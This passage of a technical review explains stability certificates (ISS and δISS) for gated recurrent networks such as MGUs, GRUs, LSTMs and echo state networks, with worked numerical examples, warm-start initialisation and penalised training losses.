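$$f = \sigma(W_f u + R_f h + b_f), \qquad \tilde h = \tanh\big(W_c u + R_c (f \circ h) + b_c\big)$$

$$h^+ = (1-f)\circ h + f \circ \tilde h$$

The superscript + marks the next time step, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of each coordinate the network replaces, and the candidate $\tilde h$ contains the new values.

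The conditions that De Carli and colleagues derive use four numbers, all based on the infinity norm:

- $r = \|R_c\|$ measures how strongly the old state acts on the candidate.
- $q = \|R_f\|$ measures how strongly the old state acts on the gate.
- $s = \sigma(\|[W_f\ R_f\ b_f]\|)$ is an upper bound on the gate.
- $p = \tanh(\|[W_c\ R_c\ b_c]\|)$ is an upper bound on the size of the candidate.

The square brackets place the matrices side by side. Since inputs and states lie between −1 and 1, the argument of the sigmoid can't exceed the sum of the absolute weights in its row. If the largest row sum is 0.85, for example, then $s = 0.70$. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the gate also never falls below $1-s$. The smallest possible $s$ is 0.5, which occurs only when all the gate's weights and biases are zero.

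**ISS** holds if

$$s\,r < 1$$

The gate scales the old state by at most $s$ and the matrix scales it by at most $r$ before it enters the candidate, and tanh does not magnify the result. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, with weight $f$ on the candidate. Each step therefore multiplies the old state's contribution by at most $1 - f(1-sr)$, which is itself at most $1-(1-s)(1-sr)$. With $s = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, this last bound is 0.91.

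**δISS** holds if

$$s + s^2 r + \frac{q}{4}\,(s r + p + 1) < 1$$

To see where the terms come from, subtract two runs $a$ and $b$ under the same input and write $\Delta$ for each difference:

$$\Delta h^+ = (1-f_a)\circ\Delta h + f_a \circ \Delta\tilde h + \Delta f \circ (\tilde h_b - h_b)$$

The part of the old state that the network keeps carries over at most $s$ times the gap, because $1-f_a \le s$.

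The candidates differ because the states inside them differ, which contributes at most $s\|\Delta h\|$, and because the gates that scale those states differ. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so the gates differ by at most $\frac{q}{4}\|\Delta h\|$. The matrix $R_c$ then scales the sum of these two terms by at most $r$, and the gate $f_a$ scales it by at most $s$, which gives a bound of $s r (s + q/4)\|\Delta h\|$.

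In the last term, the difference between the gates multiplies the distance between the candidate and the old state. That distance is at most $p + 1$, so the term contributes $\frac{q}{4}(p+1)$. The sum of the three contributions is the left-hand side of the condition.

De Carli and colleagues prove that weights that pass the δISS test also pass the ISS test. In a network of stacked layers, it is enough for each layer to pass on its own.

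The condition forces a choice between a gate that moves freely and a strong recurrent matrix. Suppose the gate responds only to the input, so that $q = 0$. The condition becomes $r < (1-s)/s^2$, and $r$ must stay below 2 at $s = 0.5$, below 1.11 at $s = 0.6$ and below 0.61 at $s = 0.7$. The limit of 2 is available only to a network whose gate is stuck at one half. At $s = 0.7$ the gate can move between 0.3 and 0.7, which is still a narrow range for a part whose purpose is to open and close. (The usual starting weights already put $s$ at 0.73 or more.)

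### The GRU condition, and why it also suits the MGU

A GRU has two separate gates. The update gate $z$ sets how much of the old state to keep, and the forget gate $f$ acts inside the candidate:

$$h^+ = z \circ h + (1-z)\circ\tanh\big(W_c u + R_c(f\circ h) + b_c\big)$$

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that this network is δISS if

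$$r\left(s_f + \frac{q_f}{4}\right) < 1 - \frac{q_z}{4}\cdot\frac{1+p}{1-s_z}$$

where the subscripts say to which gate each number belongs. This version assumes that the state starts between −1 and 1. The paper also has a version for starting states farther out, which its authors warn "might be very conservative". An engineer can normally use the milder version, since the user sets the initial state.

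De Carli and colleagues present the MGU condition as different in structure from the GRU one. Every MGU is a GRU, however. If the weights of the update gate are the forget gate's weights with opposite signs, then $z = 1-f$, and the GRU equation turns into the MGU equation. The older theorem therefore applies to the MGU without a new proof. Rearranged, it reads

$$s + (1-s)\,r\left(s+\frac{q}{4}\right) + \frac{q}{4}(p+1) < 1$$

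The middle term of the MGU condition is $s\,r(s+q/4)$. Since $s$ is at least 0.5, $1-s$ is never larger than $s$, so the GRU condition is never stricter than the MGU condition. They differ because the MGU proof bounds $f$ and $1-f$ separately. At $s = 0.7$, this allows the gate to be 70% open and 70% closed at once, although the two shares always add up to 100%.

For each condition, the table lists the values that $r$ must stay below. For $q = 0.4$, it sets $p$ to its upper limit of 1.

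| $s$ | Range of the gate | MGU condition, $q=0$ | GRU condition, $q=0$ | MGU condition, $q=0.4$ | GRU condition, $q=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

Under both conditions, a gate that responds to the state sharply limits how large the candidate's recurrent matrix can be. At $s = 0.8$ and $q = 0.4$, no nonzero matrix is allowed.

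### Three conditions for the LSTM

An LSTM carries two state vectors, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$, and has three gates:

$$c^+ = f\circ c + i \circ \tanh(W_c u + R_c h + b_c), \qquad h^+ = o\circ\tanh(c^+)$$

The forget gate $f$, input gate $i$ and output gate $o$ are sigmoids of $u$ and $h$, with upper bounds $s_f$, $s_i$ and $s_o$. All three conditions below guarantee ISS but not δISS.

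Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, require two inequalities:

$$(1+s_o)\,s_f < 1, \qquad (1+s_o)\,s_i\,\|R_c\|_1 < 1$$

The norm $\|R_c\|_1$ is the largest absolute column sum of $R_c$. The proof's Lyapunov function is the sum of the absolute values of all coordinates of $c$ and $h$. Whatever remains in the cell therefore counts once in $c$ and again, scaled by the output gate, in $h$, which explains the factor $1+s_o$. Because $s_o$ is at least 0.5, the forget gate cannot exceed two thirds.

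A later condition by Terzi and colleagues avoids most of this double counting:

$$s_f + s_o s_i\|R_c\|_2 < 1$$

De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, measure the state by its largest coordinate instead. Since $|h^+|$ is never larger than $|c^+|$, the largest coordinate of the new state is always in the cell. The output gate then drops out, along with all its weights:

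$$s_f + s_i\|R_c\|_\infty < 1$$

When $s_f = 0.6$ and $s_i = s_o = 0.7$, the 2019 test fails for every recurrent matrix, because $1.7 \times 0.6 = 1.02$ exceeds 1. The condition of Terzi and colleagues allows $\|R_c\|_2$ up to 0.82, and the 2025 condition allows $\|R_c\|_\infty$ up to 0.57.

Using fewer weights in the condition makes it simpler to use as a training penalty, but not easier to satisfy. A 4 × 4 matrix with entries of ±0.5 and perpendicular rows has norm 1 when vectors are measured by Euclidean length, but norm 2 in the infinity norm. For a matrix like $W_2$ above, the infinity norm is the smaller of the two.

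### What the worst-case bounds leave out

The slope of the sigmoid reaches its maximum of 1/4 only where the gate is one half. At a gate value of 0.9, the slope is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The MGU and GRU conditions combine a nearly open gate with the steepest slope, although the same gate can't have both at once.

The gate bound also uses the largest row sum for every unit. In a network of 50 units, one unit with large gate weights raises $s$ for the other 49. The row sums add absolute values, so weights of +2 and −2 count as 4 even if their inputs always rise and fall together and the effects cancel.

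*Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems* (Hilgert and Schwung, 2025) also attributes the conservatism of the GRU conditions to worst-case norms and slope limits that hold everywhere. A left-hand side of 1.2 therefore does not mean errors grow by 20% per step, and trained networks that fail a condition often behave stably on data.

An ISS proof also bounds how far the output can go, but Bonassi and colleagues expected this bound to be too loose for checking the safety of their LSTM. They instead estimated the output range from 2,964 random input sequences. With 99.9999% confidence, at most 1% of sequences drawn the same way drive the output beyond this range, which was close to that of the real process.

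### Narrowing the range of the state

The cheapest improvement is to replace the assumption that the hidden state can reach 1. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, do this for the LSTM by repeating one calculation:

1. Assume that the hidden state is at most 1 in size, and compute the bounds $s_f$, $s_i$, $s_o$ and $p$.
2. Bound the cell state by $\bar c = s_i\,p/(1-s_f)$. This is the level at which the most that can enter the cell equals the least that the forget gate removes.
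3. The hidden state is then at most $s_o\tanh(\bar c)$, which is less than 1. Return to the gate bounds with this smaller value.

Each round keeps the bounds the same or lowers them. The δISS test then combines the bounds in a 2 × 2 matrix for each layer:

$$\begin{pmatrix} s_f & \alpha \\ s_o s_f & \alpha s_o + \tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\|R_o\| \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac14\|R_f\|\,\bar c + s_i\|R_c\| + \tfrac14\|R_i\|\,p$$

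The rows of the matrix bound how much errors in the cell state and hidden state each contribute to the two errors at the next step. The layer passes if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. With no extra rounds, this is Terzi and colleagues' older condition for δISS.

An LSTM with one unit, one input, no biases, and all input and recurrent weights equal to 0.38 fails the older condition, which gives a spectral radius of 1.015. But the same calculation shows that the hidden state never exceeds 0.60. Using 0.60 instead of 1 as the bound on the hidden state lowers the gate bounds from 0.68 to 0.65 and the bound on the cell state from 1.37 to 1.00. The spectral radius falls to 0.92, so the network now has a certificate with the same weights.

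On 20 LSTMs with random weights, 20 rounds lowered the spectral radius by 32% on average, and all of them then passed. Each round requires only a few short formulas, which is negligible computation next to a training step. But the network must start inside the smaller range, which it does if its state starts at zero.

The same idea works for the MGU. Its candidate never exceeds $p$, so a state that starts at zero never exceeds $p$ either. This means $p$ can replace 1 wherever the proof uses the size of the state.

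### A bound on recovery time

Yoshihara and colleagues define the recovery time as the number of steps from the end of a run of faulty inputs until the output comes within a tolerance $e$ of what it would have been without the fault and stays there.

Their bound follows from the size of the invariant set, the range that the state cannot leave. However bad the faulty inputs were, the disturbed and undisturbed states are both inside that range when the fault ends. The δISS proof gives a minimum rate at which the gap between them then closes, and the norm of the output weights converts the remaining gap into a bound on the output error. The calculation uses only the weights and needs no data.

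For a network with states between −1 and 1 that contracts with factor $\lambda$, the gap after $t$ steps is at most $2\lambda^t$. If the certified factor is close to 1, like the acid network's 0.997, this bound can shrink too slowly to be useful.

The narrower range improves the bound by shrinking the initial gap and giving a faster certified rate. In the tests on random networks, it brought the estimate much closer to the measured recovery time. The gain was notably smaller for LSTMs trained on a model of two connected water tanks. In that experiment, networks trained for faster recovery also predicted the water level less accurately.

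### Choosing a better measure of distance

Norm tests fix the measure of distance in advance. In the linear example from the beginning, the matrix $A$ with the entry 10 stretched some vectors tenfold, but the weights $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 200)$ proved it stable. D’Amico, La Bella and Farina (2023), in *An Incremental Input-to-State Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend this method to networks of the form $x^+ = f(Ax + Bu)$, where each coordinate of $f$ is either a slope-limited function such as tanh or the identity. If every slope limit is 1, the network is δISS when a positive definite matrix $P$ satisfies

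$$A^\top P A - P \prec 0$$

and every row and column of $P$ that belongs to a nonlinear unit is zero off the diagonal. (For other slope limits, one first multiplies each row of $A$ by the limit of its unit.) The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 200)$ meets both requirements. The tanh network with recurrent matrix $A$ is therefore δISS, although $\|A\|$ is about 10.

The diagonal form matters because tanh shrinks the gap in each unit separately, and by different amounts. If the distance is a weighted sum of squared gaps, shrinking any of them can only reduce it. If it also contains products of gaps in different units, shrinking one gap can increase the total. Consider

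$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -1 \\ 1 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The linear system with this matrix is stable, since both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.53. In the tanh network, a strong constant input can hold the second unit near 1, and a constant input of 1 to the first unit then cancels the second unit's effect on it. The first unit then follows $h_1^+ \approx \tanh(1.2\,h_1)$, the cell with two resting states, so the network is not δISS. The entry 1.2 on the diagonal of $W$ also rules out any diagonal $P$.

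For a network with only tanh units, D'Amico and colleagues prove their condition equivalent to an earlier one for echo state networks, which rescales the units before computing the norm. Their condition is less strict for models that also contain linear coordinates, because $P$ need not be diagonal for those coordinates. NNARX models are an example, since part of their state only stores past inputs and outputs. One model in the paper, with one neuron and a memory of two steps, passes the new test but fails an earlier norm test, with a value of 0.88 against a limit of 0.71.

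The condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), so a convex solver can search for $P$. For 100 tanh units, the LMI has 100 unknowns, whereas computing the infinity norm only requires sums of absolute values. Solving the LMI is easy to justify once, on a finished network, but much harder after every weight update.

A version that needs less computation replaces every entry of $W$ with its absolute value and checks whether the spectral radius of the result is below 1. This is equivalent to choosing the rescaling that makes the infinity norm smallest. The matrix $A$ passes with a spectral radius of 0.5, but $W_1$ still fails because taking absolute values discards the signs that keep it stable.

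### Using the shape of the activation function

Lur'e-type analysis splits a system into a linear part and a set of fixed curves such as tanh, then tests whether any curves with the same limits could destabilise the linear part. For tanh, these limits are that the output lies between zero and the input (a sector limit) and the slope lies between 0 and 1.

The version that Hilgert and Schwung use adds integrals of the curves to the quadratic Lyapunov function. The function can then follow the shape of the nonlinearity, so it may certify systems that have no purely quadratic certificate. The test is again an LMI, but a much larger one, because the quadratic part covers the state and the inputs and outputs of all the curves. For 100 states and 100 tanh units, the matrix of the quadratic part has 45,150 free entries. The theorem proves only global asymptotic stability, which is weaker than δISS.

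The main limitation for recurrent networks comes from the gates in a GRU or LSTM, which multiply one state-dependent quantity by another. Hilgert and Schwung show that such products do not fit the form the theorem requires. They therefore redesigned the gated cell so that its update does fit, and report that it predicts about as accurately as a GRU or LSTM on a NASA benchmark. An engineer who already has a trained GRU or LSTM cannot apply the test to it directly, and has to either train the modified cell from scratch or go back to the norm conditions.

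## Why does ordinary training violate the condition, and how far does a stable starting point help?

Ordinary training usually starts from weights that violate the stability condition and minimises a loss that does not depend on whether the condition holds. De Carli and colleagues trained MGUs and GRUs on prediction error alone, with 30 runs for each, and neither type satisfied its δISS condition in any epoch (one pass through the training data). An engineer can move the starting weights into the stable region within seconds, but training can move them out again after a few steps.

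### A loss that measures only prediction error

In the usual procedure, which Bonassi and colleagues describe, the engineer cuts the recorded experiment into short sequences and minimises the mean squared prediction error on them. δISS concerns pairs of runs from different starting states, but this loss includes no comparison between such runs. If each sequence starts from a random state, a network that forgets its starting state slowly makes somewhat larger errors, so training favours forgetting to a degree. But the loss excludes the first steps of every sequence, which weakens this incentive, and starting every sequence from the zero state removes it.

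A unit can be unstable without affecting the loss. Suppose one unit of a network is the tanh cell with weight 1.2, receives no input and starts every training run at zero. Its state stays at zero, so the gradient for its weight is also zero and training leaves the weight at 1.2. If a fault during operation nudges the state away from zero, the state drifts to 0.66 or −0.66 and stays there.

High accuracy is therefore no sign of stability. In *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?*, Sengupta and Friston (2018) trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to add numbers and to classify film reviews. The LSTM and the GRU were over 99.8% accurate on addition and about 85% accurate on the reviews, yet some of the learned weight matrices had a few eigenvalues outside the unit circle. Such eigenvalues are weaker evidence of instability in gated networks, because the gates also affect whether the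 state grows. In an MGU near the zero state, with a constant gate value $f$ and no other inputs or biases, a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the candidate's recurrent matrix multiplies the state by $1 - f + f^2\lambda$ per step. This factor exceeds 1 only if $f\lambda > 1$, so with a half-open gate ($f = 0.5$) the eigenvalue has to exceed 2.

In *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, Revay and Manchester (2019) trained networks to predict the joint angles of a person's left leg from the motion of the other limbs, as a controller for a prosthetic leg might do. Several of the plain recurrent networks trained without a stability constraint were unstable, with unbounded prediction errors.

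Violating the condition is sometimes correct. Bonassi and colleagues advise against imposing stability when the plant has locally unstable resting points, because doing so may produce a poor model.

### The pull of long memory

A contracting network can use only recent inputs, and Miller and Hardt calculate how recent. Suppose the network contracts with factor $\lambda$, inputs are at most $B$ in size, and a change in the input changes the next state by at most $L$ times as much. Then the last $k$ inputs alone determine the state to within $\varepsilon$ if

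$$k \ge \frac{\log\big(LB/((1-\lambda)\varepsilon)\big)}{\log(1/\lambda)}$$

With $L = B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives 66 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 917 steps for $\lambda = 0.99$. A task that depends on older inputs needs a larger $\lambda$. In the tanh cell, the weight has to be at least 0.955 for a tenth of an input's effect to remain after 50 steps, and at least 0.995 for 500 steps. Five updates of 0.001 are enough to raise the weight from 0.995 to 1, where contraction ends.

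Weights can also end up well beyond the edge. Miller and Hardt trained recurrent models without a stability constraint to predict the next notes in Bach chorales. When trained on short sequences, the model had a $\lambda$ of about 3.5 and predicted unseen chorales better than a constrained model. With longer sequences, $\lambda$ fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared. They explain that exploding gradients matter less on short sequences, so training can use unstable dynamics there. This is a single dataset, but it suggests that long sequences push weights towards the edge, because memory requires a $\lambda$ near 1 and exploding gradients make a much larger $\lambda$ hard to train.

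### One update in the MGU condition

Even a small and useful update can break the condition. Take an MGU with gate bound $s = 0.6$, candidate bound $p = 0.76$, and recurrent norms $r = 0.5$ for the candidate and $q = 0.2$ for the gate. Its δISS condition reads

$$0.6 + 0.6^2\cdot 0.5 + \tfrac{0.2}{4}\,(0.6\cdot 0.5 + 0.76 + 1) = 0.88 < 1$$

so the network has a certificate. The bound $s = 0.6$ comes from a largest row sum of 0.405 in the gate's weights. Now let an update raise that sum to 0.8 by changing only input weights and biases. The gate bound rises to 0.69, and the left-hand side becomes

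$$0.69 + 0.69^2\cdot 0.5 + \tfrac{0.2}{4}\,(0.69\cdot 0.5 + 0.76 + 1) = 1.03$$

The network loses its certificate as soon as the row sum passes 0.71.

The network is still stable, however. The GRU condition, which also covers MGUs and is never stricter than the MGU condition, gives 0.89 for the new weights. The update only widens the gate's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.31–0.69, but a program that checks only the MGU condition would reject the network.

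Miller and Hardt found a similar gap between the stability test and the behaviour of an LSTM that predicts text character by character. The LSTM failed their stability condition, but it still contracted over about 80 steps when they fed it sequences from the data and searched for pairs of states that it would drive apart. This search used only sequences from the data, so it does not prove that the LSTM is stable.

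How far an update pushes the network toward violating the condition depends on which weight it changes. The table shows the effect of taking the certified network above and moving one weight in the row with the largest sum away from zero by 0.1.

| Weight that moves by 0.1 | Left-hand side (0.883 before) |
|---|---|
| Candidate, input weight or bias | 0.885 |
| Gate, input weight or bias | 0.922 |
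| Candidate, recurrent weight | 0.924 |
| Gate, recurrent weight | 0.974 |

Each of these changes leaves the certificate intact. But if one recurrent weight in the gate and one in the candidate both move by 0.1, the left-hand side becomes 1.02. The condition multiplies the norms of different matrices, so how far one weight can safely move depends on the current values of the others. An optimiser that updates all the weights at once can therefore break the condition even if each change would be safe on its own.

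Ordinary training can violate the condition because the optimiser does not compute how far the weights are from the boundary of the stable region. Adam, which De Carli and colleagues use, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A weight whose gradient keeps its sign therefore moves by about the learning rate at every step, even if this barely improves the fit. At their learning rate of 0.001, a single gate bias can raise the row sum from 0.405 to 0.71 in about 305 steps. The learning rate falls by 10% every 200 epochs, but even with only one update per epoch, a weight can still move about 1.3 over 2,000 epochs.

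### When gradient descent diverges

An unstable start can also ruin the training itself. Miller and Hardt prove this for a linear system with one adjustable weight $a$:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Every input is 1 and every target is 1, so the exact solution is $a = 0$. After $T$ steps the state is $h_T = 1 + a + \dots + a^{T-1}$, and the gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12(h_T-1)^2$ is

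$$(h_T - 1)\,\frac{dh_T}{da}$$

If $|a| > 1$, both factors grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Miller and Hardt show that in this case, gradient descent with step size $1/i$ at step $i$ moves further and further from the solution on long sequences.

With $T = 10$ and $a = 1.5$, the final state is 113 instead of 1, and the gradient is about 60,900. The first step moves $a$ in the right direction but much too far, to about −60,900, and the second step moves it to about $10^{82}$.

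Starting inside the stable region allows much larger steps. From $a = 0.5$, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 converges to zero, while from $a = 1.5$ the same step size takes the weight to about −6,100. But a stable start does not make every step size safe. With a step size of 1, the first step from 0.5 takes the weight to −3.45, outside the stable region, and it then diverges.

The proof shows only that training can fail in this way. The example has no tanh to limit the state and uses plain gradient descent. Many practitioners cap the length of the gradient, which prevents such jumps. Adam would also avoid them here, because it would move from 1.5 towards zero in steps of about 0.001.

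### The usual starting weights

The usual initialisation of an MGU draws the input weights from a range that keeps signal strength similar from layer to layer (Glorot initialisation), makes the recurrent matrices orthogonal so that they preserve vector lengths, and sets the forget-gate biases to 1. De Carli and colleagues write that this initialisation is likely to violate the stability conditions, but a lower bound shows that it always violates their δISS condition.

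Each row of an orthogonal matrix has Euclidean length 1, so the absolute values of its entries add up to at least 1. This gives $r \ge 1$ and $q \ge 1$. The gate's row sum includes the bias as well and is therefore at least 2, so $s \ge \sigma(2) = 0.88$. The candidate's row sum is at least 1, so $p \ge \tanh(1) = 0.76$. The left-hand side of the condition is then at least

$$0.88 + 0.88^2 + \tfrac14\,(0.88 + 0.76 + 1) = 0.88 + 0.78 + 0.66 = 2.32$$

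against a limit of 1. In real networks it is larger. The absolute row sums of a random 7 × 7 orthogonal matrix average about 2.2, and if both norms have this value, the left-hand side is at least 5.2. For 64 units the average row sum is about 6.4, which gives about 21.

De Carli and colleagues use the forget bias to illustrate the problem, but removing that bias would not be enough to satisfy the condition. With zero biases and orthogonal matrices, the left-hand side is still at least 1.89. The usual initialization also violates the milder GRU condition, where the left-hand side is at least 1.44.

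Such a network may still be stable. With no input and a state close to zero, the gate is about 0.73, and the next state is roughly $0.27\,h + 0.53\,R_c h$. Since $R_c$ preserves length, the state shrinks by at least about a fifth at every step. This holds only near zero, where the default network behaves far better than a value of 2.32 or more would suggest.

The defaults exist to make training work. Revay and Manchester explain that gradients vanish in a model that is too stable and explode in an unstable one. For example, a factor of 1.1 per step multiplies a gradient by 117 over 50 steps. An orthogonal matrix has a factor of exactly 1, so it causes neither problem. But a contraction condition needs a factor below 1 in the measure of distance that the proof uses, and nearly every orthogonal matrix has a factor above 1 in the infinity norm.

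The forget bias of 1 probably comes from the LSTM, where it initially keeps about 73% of the cell state per step instead of 50%, so 4% is left after ten steps instead of 0.1%. In the MGU, however, a gate value near 1 means that the network replaces its state, so a bias of 1 keeps only 27% of the old state directly. A bias of −1 would keep 73% without changing the stability condition, which uses only the bias's absolute value.

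### The warm start

De Carli and colleagues keep the usual initialisation but add a short optimisation before training. If $D(\theta)$ is the left-hand side of the δISS condition for one layer, they solve

$$\min_\theta\ \big(\max\{D(\theta) - (1-\mu),\ 0\}\big)^2$$

with a safety margin $\mu = 0.01$. The training data play no part in it. The expression is zero once $D$ is at most 0.99 and grows with the square of the violation above that. Because the condition concerns each layer separately, they can solve the problem one layer at a time.

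They start from the usual random weights and use a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients. This helps near the boundary, where the gradient of a squared violation becomes very small. The method cannot get trapped at a local minimum outside the target region, because shrinking all the weights together always lowers $D$. In their experiments the warm start took a few seconds, while training an MGU took 1.2 hours.

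The aim is to stay as close as possible to the usual weights, but the objective has no term for that distance. Closeness instead depends on using a local method that starts at those weights and stops when the violation is gone. The method therefore tends to stop close to $D = 0.99$, just inside the stable region. This probably preserves more of the network's initial memory than a start deep inside the region, but leaves little room for later updates.

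### Small weights and richer dynamics

One can also make the starting weights small. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Sequential Least Squares* (Bemporad, 2022) sets all biases to zero and multiplies the usual random weights by a factor, 0.15 in all its experiments, to avoid unstable initial dynamics. The paper uses a different kind of recurrent network, but the idea also applies to the MGU. For seven units and one input, zero biases and a factor of 0.15 bring the left-hand side of the δISS condition to 0.96 or less for every random draw. For 64 units, the same factor gives recurrent norms of about 0.96 and a left-hand side of at least 1.8, which violates the condition, so larger networks need a smaller factor.

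The drawback is a very short initial memory. In a tanh cell with weight 0.15, at most 0.05% of an input's effect remains after four steps. Training has to enlarge the weights before the network can learn from older inputs, which moves them back towards the boundary.

Bemporad considers later divergence unlikely because his algorithm accepts a step only if it lowers the overall loss. If a step makes the states blow up on the training data, the loss rises and the algorithm shortens the step. This check protects against the runaway in Miller and Hardt's example, but it cannot prevent a gradual move from 0.9 to 1.2 in the tanh cell if each step improves the fit. Bemporad does not claim to guarantee stability, and he suggests that one could add methods to enforce it.

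Revay and Manchester want a starting network that is stable but still has some long memory. They draw random recurrent weights whose eigenvalues spread over a disc of radius $\alpha$, then use convex optimisation to find the nearest contracting network. They can do this because they write the network in a form for which the contracting weights make up a convex set. For a simulated test system they chose $\alpha = 1.2$, which puts about 31% of the random eigenvalues outside the unit circle. Networks initialised this way trained significantly faster than the same architecture with ordinary random weights, even when Revay and Manchester did not enforce stability afterwards. They compared only training speed in that case, not whether the networks remained contracting.

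### Fixing the recurrent weights

A network that starts stable stays stable throughout training if its recurrent weights never change. Echo state networks work this way. *Combining Robust Control and Machine Learning for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2023) explains that they have a large, sparsely connected layer of units, the reservoir, with fixed random weights, and that training fits only the output weights, by linear regression. "Echo state" refers to the property that the influence of the initial state fades. Bonassi and colleagues note that these networks also avoid the vanishing-gradient problem, because least squares replaces backpropagation through time.

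Bugliari Armenio, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *Echo State Networks*, derive a stability condition for these networks. *Scenario optimization for optimal training of Echo State Networks* (2019) summarises it as the norm test for the plain tanh network, $\|W_x\| < 1$, applied to the recurrent weights $W_x$. The engineer can satisfy it before training by dividing the random matrix $W_x$ by slightly more than its norm.

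Bonassi and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, that all eigenvalues of the random matrix have magnitude below 1. This does not guarantee δISS. The 2 × 2 matrix from the discussion of diagonal weights had eigenvalues of magnitude 0.53, yet the tanh network using it had two resting states under a constant input.

Many echo state networks also feed their own output back into the reservoir. Leaving out a direct term from the previous input, such a network is

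$$x^+ = \tanh(W_x x + W_u u + W_y y), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,x$$

Substituting the output into the state update gives an effective recurrent matrix of $W_x + W_y W_{\text{out}}$, which contains the trained weights. For a single unit with $W_x = 0.5$ and $W_y = 1$, if the regression gives $W_{\text{out}} = 0.7$, the update becomes $x^+ = \tanh(1.2\,x + W_u u)$. This is the cell with two resting states, even though $W_x$ is well below 1.

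This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees δISS with respect to both $u$ and $y$, with $y$ as an external input. That assumption is appropriate while the network receives measured outputs from the plant. When the network predicts many steps ahead from its own outputs, the engineer has to test the combined matrix. The same sum appears in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022), in the stability analysis of an echo state controller that feeds back its own output.

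Because the output weights come from a single regression, one check afterwards is enough. A network without output feedback needs no check, since its output weights don't affect the state. However, training cannot adapt the reservoir to the task, so the reservoir has to be large enough to contain useful dynamics by chance. Bugliari Armenio and colleagues modify the training to reduce the size of the network.

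### How long a stable start lasts

If the recurrent weights do change, a stable start guarantees the certificate only while they stay close enough to their starting values. For example, if the MGU with the left-hand side of 0.88 has seven units and one input, and no weight moves by more than 0.001 per step, the certificate holds for at least 11 steps. The twelfth can break it in the worst case, where every weight in the decisive rows moves away from zero at every step. The first such step raises this network's left-hand side by about 0.01, which is all the margin left when a warm start stops at 0.99.

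Real updates rarely all point outwards, so the certificate will usually last longer than that. But training takes thousands of steps, too many for the calculation to cover. De Carli and colleagues therefore combine the warm start with a penalty in the loss. Even with both, the median run satisfied the condition in only 85% of epochs, compared with 80% for the penalty alone.

A warm start guarantees that training returns a certified network if the training program saves the right weights. The algorithm of De Carli and colleagues stores the warm-started network before training begins, and replaces it only with a network that satisfies the condition and has a lower validation error. In the worst case, it returns the untrained network it started with.

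## Can a penalty in the loss keep the condition satisfied?

A penalty in the loss can move a network into the stable region, but it cannot guarantee that every update keeps the network there. Training with a penalty produces certified networks because the program also checks the stability condition and saves only weights that satisfy it.

Engineers use penalties mainly because the common training algorithms cannot handle constraints. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) explains that the standard method for constrained problems alternates between updating the network's weights and updating a multiplier for each constraint, whereas a penalty works with ordinary training unchanged. It also warns that penalties do not guarantee that the constraints hold, and that the weight on each penalty needs careful, ad hoc tuning.

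### The penalised loss

For the MGU, De Carli and colleagues minimise

$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{MSE}(\theta) + \rho \sum_{l} \max\{D_l(\theta) - (1-\mu),\ 0\}$$

where MSE is the mean squared prediction error and $D_l$ is the left-hand side of the δISS condition for layer $l$. The penalty weight $\rho$ sets the cost of a violation. The safety margin $\mu$ lowers the threshold from 1 to $1-\mu$, so that the penalty starts before the network loses its certificate. Both are 0.01 in all their experiments. A layer with $D = 1.2$ then adds $0.01 \times 0.21 = 0.0021$ to the loss.

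Below the threshold, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so training proceeds as it would without a penalty. This helps accuracy, because the penalty does not distort the fit of a network that is already stable. But the penalty also does not prevent an update from moving the network from just inside the boundary to outside it.

Above the threshold, the gradient has to pass through the norms in $D$. The infinity norm of a matrix is its largest absolute row sum, so its derivative is +1 or −1 for each nonzero entry in that row, depending on the entry's sign, and 0 for every other row. For example:

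$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla\|R\|_\infty = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting 0.05 times this gradient moves both entries of the first row towards zero and lowers the norm from 1.1 to 1.0. After another such step, both rows sum to 0.9, and the norm then falls further only if both rows shrink. The derivative does not exist at a tie, so the software picks one of the rows. By contrast, a gradient step on the spectral norm (the largest singular value) usually changes every entry of the matrix.

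The gates can weaken the penalty's effect far from the stable region. In the MGU condition, the derivative of the gate bound $s$ with respect to the gate's largest row sum is $s(1-s)$. This derivative is 0.24 at a row sum of 0.4, but only 0.0003 at a row sum of 8. The penalty therefore hardly affects the gate's input weights and biases until the gate's recurrent weights have shrunk.

The GRU condition has the opposite problem. It contains the factor $1/(1-s_z)$, which equals $1 + e^x$ when $x$ is the update gate's largest row sum, so the penalty grows exponentially with the gate's weights. This may be one reason why a penalty alone kept the GRU inside its stable region more reliably than the MGU in experiments by De Carli and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the GRU having more parameters.

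### A problem with one weight

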